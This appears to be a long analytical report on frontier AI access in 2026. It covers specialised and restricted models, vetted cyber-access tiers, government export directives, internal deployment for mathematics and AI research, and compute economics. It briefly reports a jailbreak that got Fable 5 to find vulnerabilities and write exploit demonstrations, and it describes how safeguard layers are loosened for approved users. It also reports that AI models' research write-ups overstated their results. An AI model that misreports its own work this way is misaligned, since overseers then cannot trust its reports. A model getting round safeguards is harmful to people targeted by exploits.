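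It is harder to tell whether the same has happened to Rosalind. The June model scored 27.5% on MedChemBench. In September, OpenAI reported 47.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 49.3% for GPT-6 Astra. By November, the same two models scored 58.2% and 83.3%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Leads MedChemBench With 84.5% Score* (2026). Because GPT-6 Astra's score rose 34 points in about two months, the test or its scoring almost certainly changed, so Rosalind's June score can't be compared with the later ones.

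Comparing models on the same version of a test is safer. In June, Rosalind's specialised training raised scores by about 10% on MedChemBench and 6% on GeneBench, relative to GPT-5.5. Moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra raised the MedChemBench score by 4% on the September version and 43% on the November one. It also added 15% on GeneBench Pro, a harder successor to GeneBench, but less than 1% on LifeSciBench, OpenAI's broad test of life-science research. A new general model can therefore add more than Rosalind's specialised training did, but not on every test.

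General models are also doing work that used to require specialised ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence that proteins designed by its general models bound to five targets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *GPT-6登顶第一，AlphaFold之后最大震撼，成抗体预测最强AI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra came top in a test of predicting whether antibodies would make practical drugs, without specialised tools or training on antibody data. But the other models it was compared with were also leading general models, and one researcher responded by asking what specialised models usually score.

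A developer can bring a specialised model up to date by repeating the extra training on a newer general model. OpenAI published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) on 30 October, at least seven weeks after it released GPT-6 Astra, and released GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after that. Customers that want both the newest general abilities and the specialised training may often have to wait, but the data and tests behind the specialised model remain useful for each new version.

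Who owns the data determines whether competitors can get the same benefit. Amgen, Moderna and Novo Nordisk all use Rosalind, so the training OpenAI added gives none of them an advantage over the others. It may help all three against a small company that OpenAI hasn't approved. A drug company's own experimental results can give it an advantage, because OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default and competitors can't get those results by buying a subscription. If the company keeps running experiments, it can use the new results with every new model, and a competitor would have to repeat the laboratory work to catch up.

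## Models open only to approved organisations

GPT-Rosalind requires approval, but the best-documented vetted-access programmes are in cybersecurity, where a model that finds a software flaw can help someone fix it or exploit it. OpenAI tells applicants to its Daybreak programme that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access.

Restricted models don't necessarily cost more than public ones. In June 2026, Anthropic launched the restricted Claude Mythos 5 and the public Claude Fable 5 at the same price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A company that could afford Fable 5 could also afford Mythos 5, but it needed Anthropic's permission to use it.

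### From application to withdrawal

The table shows the three access tiers in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which the company introduced in October 2026. Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| Tier | Main work it permits | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
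| Red Team Access | Red teaming, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Red teaming of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants need a paid account. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe the security work they want to do.

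Red Team applicants must also confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. A testing firm can prove its record with an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A small firm without either must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent client work. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government.

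OpenAI asks similar questions about identity and purpose. It also considers the applicant's ability to strengthen the "cybersecurity ecosystem", which seems to favour a large security vendor over someone who looks after one hospital's network.

Approved customers then get looser safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with Trusted Access for Cyber, the approval scheme behind Daybreak, by comparing how three versions of GPT-5.5 handled requests about a published vulnerability. The ordinary version refused to write code that exploited it. The version for approved defenders wrote the code but wouldn't run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, offered to a smaller group, built a tool for attacking live targets and tried it on a test service. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, not more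 capable.

Approval may remove only one layer of a model's safeguards. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests and uses separate systems to screen inputs and outputs. In August, OpenAI split Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removed the screening from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with further training in security work and fewer refusals.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that Sol, with all its safeguards, completed 1.5% of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. Sol completed 2.0% with Blue, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the screening made almost no difference for these requests because Sol itself still refused them. The test measured whether a model responded, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.6-Cyber was much better at the work. On another OpenAI test, which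 required models to find vulnerabilities and write a report, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below Sol.

What a customer may do also depends on the model. By late November, a customer with only Blue approval got the standard safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and individuals couldn't apply for Red approval. Anthropic lets approved individuals use Mythos 5.2 with looser safeguards for defensive work. An independent researcher analysing malware could therefore get more help from Anthropic's restricted model than from OpenAI's newest public one.

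Both companies continue to monitor customers after approving them. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts, which makes approved accounts harder to steal. Under ordinary approval, neither company lets customers use the looser safeguards to serve clients.

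Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### Restricted launches in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations got access.

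Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits. At the estimated $425 for a 100-million-token run, the full amount would pay for about 235,000 runs, or about 4,700 for each of the first 50 or so organisations if split evenly.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

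President Trump signed an executive order on advanced models the same day. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a voluntary framework and doesn't authorise a mandatory licence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified threshold for cyber abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

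On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for possible misuse. When they flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but at launch it applied to most requests about biology and chemistry and some about cybersecurity. The chemist with the battery question might therefore have paid for Fable 5 and got an answer from Opus 4.8.

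Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, including Americans.

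The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

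On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Mythos 5 returned first to a group of US organisations, so Anthropic's foreign partners waited longer.

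OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request. Quartz (2026) reported roughly 20 partners. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared customers' names with the government and received feedback on them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model, and the administration approved a general release on 9 July.

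OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to organisations in Daybreak, on 3 September. It was the first OpenAI model to cross the company's "critical" threshold for cyber abilities, and OpenAI wanted to give businesses time to fix vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced the model's general availability through Amazon's cloud service on 8 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

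Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was also open only to selected users when Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, ranked it first in late October. There is no confirmed date for a general release.

| Model | Restricted launch | General release | Wait | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 9 June, as Fable 5 | 63 days | A successor with stricter safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | 9 June, as Fable 5 | None | Same underlying model with stricter safeguards |
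| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days | Apparently the same model |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | By 8 September | At most 5 days | Same model without the strongest cyber abilities |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | By late October | Not confirmed | Unknown | Unknown |

For someone who wanted a model for coding or office work, these waits were short. For someone who needed a working exploit to test their own network, the general release often didn't help. Independent researchers got a standard way to apply for a Mythos model with looser safeguards on 6 October, 182 days after the launch of Mythos Preview. (Maintainers of open-source software could apply earlier through a separate programme.)

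The executive order's process could lengthen the wait for general release. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then ran a 13-day preview like OpenAI's, the public would get the model 43 days after officials did.

### How dangerous the models are

Developers who restrict a model argue that people could misuse it to cause serious harm and that defenders need time to prepare. They also have to show that vetting can give defenders access while keeping attackers out.

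There is good evidence that Mythos Preview could find dangerous flaws. Anthropic says it found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. Anthropic had a commercial interest in impressive results, but the maintainers of both systems have patched the flaws, so they were evidently real.

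The usual objection is that rivals will catch up. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

OpenAI took less time. On 26 June, 80 days after Mythos Preview launched, it said that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with that model on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, while using about a third as many output tokens. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

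One company's restrictions can't keep an ability from spreading if its competitors will soon have it too. The restrictions can still delay misuse if those competitors also restrict their models, as OpenAI did. An open-weight model of the same strength would undermine the restrictions more, because no developer could monitor its use.

The risk also depends on what attackers can already do. If Anthropic's tests were right, the export directive cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 because of an exploit that weaker public models could also produce. Anthropic has since proposed that developers judge a jailbreak partly by how much it lets an attacker do that existing tools don't. Developers would also consider how many kinds of attack the jailbreak allows, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

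Attackers can also do a lot with an ordinary model. Louise Marie Hurel's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model and its own software to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. Hurel worries that attention to the strongest models distracts from basic protections such as login security. Both deserve attention, though, because better login security wouldn't fix a flaw like the one in OpenBSD.

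### Whether a head start helps defenders

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The company said progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. How much a head start helps defenders therefore depends on how many vulnerabilities they can fix before it ends.

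The 63 days before Fable 5 were probably enough for many repairs. Astra's general release came within five days, which seems very short, but the safeguards on the public version gave approved defenders a longer advantage in the most sensitive work.

Most defenders didn't get a head start. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. Project Glasswing had about 200 members at the time, no more than about 0.2% of that number.

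Anthropic defends its choice of partners by saying it picked organisations whose software many others use. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. When a partner patches an operating system, a small hospital that installs the update benefits even if it has never heard of Project Glasswing. But the patch won't fix mistakes in the hospital's own software or settings, and if its technician tries to find them with Fable 5, the safeguards may block the work.

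*Cut Off*, a May 2026 essay by Leicht, describes start-ups and allied governments finding only a few US corporations on the list of Mythos partners, though the June expansion made this less true. Leicht expects frontier access to stay scarce because of security worries, a shortage of compute and growing US government involvement. Start-ups that can't afford lawyers and lobbyists might get the strongest models only inside other companies' products, if at all.

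Developers have started using such products to reach small defenders. In August, Anthropic let business customers on its Enterprise plan scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because an attacker can't steer the model towards writing an exploit.

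Anthropic is also putting Mythos 5 into other security companies' tools and has offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source software. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar partner programme.

This works fairly well for the small hospital, which mostly needs patches and alerts, but less well for a start-up that wants to build a new kind of security tool, because the start-up would itself need to direct the model.

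### Whether vetting chooses the right users

An ID check can establish who an applicant is, and a certificate or client report can show that they do security work. These checks can't predict what the applicant will do later or whether someone will steal their account, so the programmes also rely on monitoring and account security.

Even accurate vetting leads to many mistakes when enough organisations apply. Suppose 100,000 organisations apply and 100 of them intend to misuse the model. If reviewers accept 5% of these and reject 5% of the others, they let in 5 attackers and turn away about 5,000 honest defenders. Stricter checks would probably keep out more attackers but also exclude more small firms that have trouble documenting their work.

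Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were launch partners. Smaller competitors had to wait, and some may have lost customers to companies that could advertise what Mythos had found.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have an interest in which companies they approve, since those companies become paying customers and may build products on their models. None of this shows that either company chose its partners unfairly. Critical software often comes from large companies, so choosing partners fairly on security grounds would also favour many of them.

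Anthropic's October rules improve on an invitation list because applicants know what evidence to provide, and rejected firms can improve their applications and reapply. But Anthropic still judges the reapplications too, and its published rules don't mention an independent appeal.

### Who should decide

The government's part in these decisions is harder to examine. RUSI argues that decisions about who may use frontier models are moving from open politics into national security. Hurel calls this process "securitisation", in which officials present an issue as an urgent threat and a smaller group then decides it with less debate and disclosure.

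Hurel accepts that developers may have good reasons for tiered access, but objects to tiers without public criteria or any recourse for people denied access. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, publicly sets out the European regulator's powers to demand information and evaluate models. Governments can therefore examine powerful AI without keeping the rules secret. However, there is some case for keeping the exact cyber tests classified, because publishing them might help attackers or let developers train models to pass them.

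Hurel also asks whether a cyber review needs 30 days or whether that was just the figure the parties could agree on. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, suggests that the figure was largely negotiated. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

Hurel warns that secret, case-by-case decisions will leave each company to negotiate alone with a government that can punish it. Hurel also warns that such decisions may push other countries to build their own models or adopt Chinese open-weight ones. The June directive makes this second warning more credible, because customers in allied countries lost Fable 5 overnight for reasons unrelated to their own conduct.

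In the United States, Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab makes a related complaint, calling the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime" (quoted in Roytburg and Nolan). The executive order disclaims mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department used its export powers to shut down Fable 5. After seeing this happen to a competitor, a company may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request.

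OpenAI agreed to the government's request for GPT-5.6, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It described the preview as a short-term step towards a wider release while the company worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

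OpenAI has a commercial interest in selling its models quickly, and it doesn't oppose all restricted access, since it runs Daybreak and limited Astra's launch itself. It could still accept a developer's own limits on a few dangerous uses and oppose a government list of customers for the whole model without contradicting itself. The GPT-5.6 preview kept Sol from people who only wanted help with a spreadsheet, whereas Daybreak mainly restricts security work.

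Anthropic would accept a stronger role for the government. In its June statement, the company said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law. A statute could give companies and their customers rights they can defend in court, whereas the executive order expressly creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government.

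## What developers keep for their own use

Internal deployment often lets a developer's own staff use a model before any approved partner or customer can. Unlike customers, staff have no subscription limit on inference compute, and they can run as many copies of the model on one problem as the company's chips allow.

Staff still face some limits, because a chip that runs an employee's agents can't serve a customer or train the next model at the same time. The company has to judge whether the employee's work is worth the lost capacity.

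Developers disclose little about this use. The section on internal deployment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is less than a page long. Outsiders learn more from the results developers choose to publish, and in 2026 the most striking of these were in mathematics.

### The mathematics results

The table shows three sets of results that OpenAI announced between August and October 2026, all from models the public couldn't use at the time.

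| Announced | Model | Problems | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August | An internal version of Astra | Ten, open for at least a decade | Tokens worth about $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices |
| 8 September | An internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra | Navier–Stokes | 10,000 agents for 88 hours |
| 6 October | An internal frontier model | 372 of about 4,000 attempted | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result, on average |

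The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can. OpenAI's October announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, links to the Navier–Stokes post when it mentions the internal model, so OpenAI probably used the same model or a closely related one.

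The October release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. At first, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others.

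Other developers also have internal models that can do such work. On 2 December, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. An internal Claude research model constructed a transformation that doesn't. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that three independent checking programs accepted the formal proof and that the statement it proves matches the original problem.

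### How much compute the results took

Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking uses 1 million to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. A Pro subscriber could put that much compute into a problem in an afternoon, but couldn't choose the model that OpenAI used. So for most of the 372 problems, access to an unreleased model probably mattered more than a large budget for each problem.

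OpenAI's budget also let it try thousands of problems without knowing which ones the model could solve. It attempted nearly 11 problems for every result. If the failed attempts used as much compute as the successful ones, the whole project cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. The failures may have cost more, since agents in *Beyond Task Success* typically took about twice as many rounds when they failed. A subscriber who spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, one after another, would need 500 days.

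Some of the results took much more than three hours. One was a proof that a strip of the plane contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which governs how regularly prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI said this result didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer from this that it used far more compute.

The Navier–Stokes proof is the clearest case of running many copies. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the agents worked for a total of 880,000 agent-hours, which would take a single agent about a century. OpenAI put the compute cost in the millions of dollars, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026). That is thousands of times the estimated cost of a typical October result. A rich customer could pay that much, but could only run a public model. It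 is unclear how many of the 10,000 agents the proof needed.

The August results seem to have been cheap by comparison. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* appears to give $2,000 as the cost of solving all ten problems, although Willison (2026) read it as the cost of each one. Astra went on sale at 2.5 times Sol's price per token, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A customer buying the same number of Astra tokens would therefore have paid about $5,000 if the $2,000 covered all ten problems, or up to $50,000 if it covered only one.

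Willison also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. A mathematics department therefore can't use the August figure to estimate the cost of solving a problem of its own choosing. Willison mentioned a larger budget at Anthropic, which had just spent $100,000 on tokens to look for cryptographic weaknesses with Claude Mythos Preview.

### What public models might have achieved

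The size of OpenAI's advantage depends on how many of the same problems a public model would have solved with the same compute. This was already uncertain in August, when the blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that outsiders didn't know how far Astra was ahead of the public models Fable and Sol in mathematics.

Existing benchmarks are of little help. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so a better model could gain at most two points on that test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra also set a record on the mathematics version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. Astra, the public model, was therefore very strong at mathematics and might have solved some of the October problems.

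A fair comparison with the internal model would test Astra on all 4,000 problems, with the same prompts and token budgets and no access to the published solutions. Testing Astra only on the 372 problems that the internal model solved would make it look far weaker than it is. If the two models were equally good and each had an independent 9.3% chance of solving any problem on the list, Astra would solve only about 35 of the 372.

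The First Proof challenge of February 2026 avoided some of these difficulties. Eleven mathematicians took ten problems from their own unpublished work and allowed one week to solve them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten, and eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that the model probably solved at least five. OpenAI first claimed six. The mathematicians chose the problems before anyone knew which ones a model could solve, so the choice didn't favour the internal model.

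An internal model may also benefit from customers' work. ClawBeat reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge put drafts of their research into OpenAI's Codex, and allege that the drafts may have influenced the Navier–Stokes solution. Buckmaster asked whether they could have helped train the model. OpenAI reportedly didn't rule out that usage data in general improves its models. The case illustrates a risk for researchers who use a product whose developer is working on the same problem, though it doesn't establish that the drafts played any part.

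### How long outsiders wait

Developers rarely announce when their staff start using a model, but published results give a latest possible date. OpenAI had an internal version of Astra by 1 August and launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the lag was at least 33 days. The actual lag must be longer, because OpenAI's staff had to prepare the manuscripts and formal proofs before 1 August.

OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September, so the agents must have started work by the 5th. OpenAI was therefore using a model stronger than Astra within two days of Astra's launch, when some paying customers may still have been waiting for Astra. On 6 October, at least 31 days after the agents started, OpenAI said it was still working to release the stronger model responsibly. If that model later became GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, OpenAI was using it at least 73 days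 before its release.

For Anthropic, the 63 days between the partner launch of Claude Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5 give a similar lower limit.

These lags aren't new. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes an OpenAI researcher who said that staff at leading developers usually know months before anyone else what the newest models can do.

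For part of that time, staff have only an early version, which may be less reliable than the one customers get. Developers also use part of the delay for safety testing and for building the capacity to serve millions of people. But a mathematician competing with the developer to solve a problem is still behind, whatever the reason for the delay. OpenAI published the answers to the ten August problems a month before customers could try Astra on them.

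### How much computing the developers have

The leading developers use a large share of the world's AI computing, but probably not most of it. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an essay for Epoch AI (You, 2026), estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the operational supply at the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference. The essay converts the electric power capacity that OpenAI disclosed into the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. The equivalent of about 20 million H100s had been sold worldwide by then, but data centres take time to install new chips. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and OpenAI had 11% of them. If it takes six, about 12 million were running and OpenAI had 14%.

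You thinks including Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta would bring the combined share to under half. The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain, because both companies also use their chips for cloud customers and other products. You expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares to rise, since both have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole.

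Many organisations outside the five therefore have large amounts of compute. A cloud company or a government could run 10,000 agents for 88 hours, but only with a model that a developer was willing to sell or give away.

It is harder to find out how each developer divides its computing between research and customers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments, such as testing whether a new training method still works in a larger model. If that applied to OpenAI at the end of 2025, experiments used the equivalent of more than 850,000 H100s, which left less than half of its computing for customers and final training runs combined. The share for customers may have grown since then, because the number of users and the use of agents have increased.

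A developer's experiments consist largely of training runs, so not all of this computing is available for employees' agents. But the company can shift some of it between uses. The Navier–Stokes run needed 10,000 agents for less than four days, and a developer of OpenAI's size could probably free up that capacity by postponing other work.

### Whether internal use speeds up AI research

A developer can use its internal models for AI research. If they help find better training methods, the next model arrives sooner, and the developer's staff can use that one before outsiders too. Epoch AI argues that this could widen the capability gap between developers even if their relative amounts of compute stayed the same. In April 2026 it thought the gains from using AI for AI research were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and it expected that to change within a few years.

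Keeping a model internal can also slow competitors down. Smaller developers often train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, and Epoch AI tentatively estimates that this lets them reach similar abilities with several times less compute. They can't train on the outputs of a model that only its developer can query.

How much of a lead a developer gains by keeping a model for its own research depends on how much better that model is than the public ones, because competitors use AI in their research too. Suppose two developers would each need 12 months to make the same advance without AI. If an internal model makes the first 50% faster and a public model makes the second 40% faster, they finish in 8 months and about 8.6 months, a lead of about two and a half weeks for the first. If the second had no AI help, the lead would be four months.

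The parts of research that AI doesn't speed up also limit the gain. If writing code takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes 70% as long as before. An agent can propose experiments quickly, but running them still requires chips, which favours the developers that have the most chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI.

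Anthropic's models seem to be playing a quickly growing part in its research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude also wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

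The two percentages measure different things. If a researcher decides what to test and Claude writes all the code, Claude hasn't led the work. The 26% is the more relevant figure, but it comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led. It also measures a share of the work, not how much faster the work went. If Claude mostly took over routine projects, they could account for much less than a quarter of the progress.

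Epoch AI tested a harder part of research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

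That is fairly strong evidence that these public models couldn't replace a good researcher on this problem. It is weaker evidence about internal deployment, where a stronger model may work alongside people who choose the questions and catch its overstatements. The test also covered only one method.

Anthropic's figures and Epoch AI's test are compatible, because a model can lead many projects whose goals and methods are clear and still fail to invent a new training method. Success in mathematics may not carry over to inventing training methods, because a computer can check a formal proof, while a researcher may need an expensive training run to test whether a new method works.

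Together, the evidence makes it likely that internal models already save developers a good deal of labour, but it doesn't yet establish that these models are widening the lead. To establish that, a developer would have to measure how much faster its research goes with the internal model than with the best public one.

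## Whether the gap closes over time

However far ahead a developer's internal model is, other people will probably get one as good later, for less money. By then the developer may have a better model, so a capability gap can remain even after others catch up to the earlier one.

### Two effects of better efficiency

The cost of training a model to a given standard falls every year, because chips do more computing per dollar and researchers find methods that need less computing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects. The access effect is that a given ability gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys more ability.

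Training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs to classify, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power AI chips provide per dollar doubled about every two years, and that better methods halved the compute needed for image classification every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost about 160-fold in four years, which accounts for most of the fall.

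Suppose a large company, a smaller firm and a hobbyist each train models on a fixed budget, and none of their models yet has a particular useful ability. As training becomes more efficient, the company gets a model with that ability first, then the firm, then the hobbyist. But by then the same efficiency gains have also improved the company's models, so it still leads.

A richer developer's lead shrinks if the ability has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a rich developer has almost nothing left to gain on that task. If the richer developer keeps raising its budget, as the leading developers have, its lead grows. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

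### The meek-models argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that a developer on a small fixed budget will eventually come close to one whose budget grows exponentially, because returns to compute diminish. They call the small developer's models "meek".

Their measure of ability is the loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For each token in a test text, they take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. It depends on training compute as follows:

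L = A × C^(−α) + L₀

- L is the loss.
- C is the training compute, in arithmetic operations.
- A is a constant that sets the scale, about 1,070.
- α (alpha) sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows, and is about 0.155.
- L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, about 1.7, because text is never fully predictable.

With this α, ten times more compute removes about 30% of the loss above L₀. The next tenfold increase removes 30% of what remains, which is a smaller amount.

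Both developers start with compute C₀. Each year, better chips multiply what a dollar buys by g_h = 1.4, and better methods multiply it by g_a = 2.8. The large developer also multiplies its spending by g_i, about 3.6. After t years, the difference in loss is

gap = A × [(g_h × g_a)^t × C₀]^(−α) − A × [(g_h × g_a × g_i)^t × C₀]^(−α).

The gap first rises, then shrinks towards zero because both terms do. Gundlach and colleagues start both developers at $1,000, which by their estimate paid for a leading model in 2017. With their numbers, the gap peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. A gap of 0.20 means the large developer's model typically gives the right next token a probability about 22% higher. At 0.01, the difference is about 1%.

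By the tenth year the large developer is spending about $366 million on a model, which is realistic. By the twentieth it would be spending over $130 trillion, more than the world economy now produces in a year. Spending would have to stop growing long before then, which would help the small developer catch up.

The timing is less certain than the direction. If α is 0.057, an older estimate, the gap peaks after about ten years instead of three, which makes a big difference to anyone competing with a large developer today.

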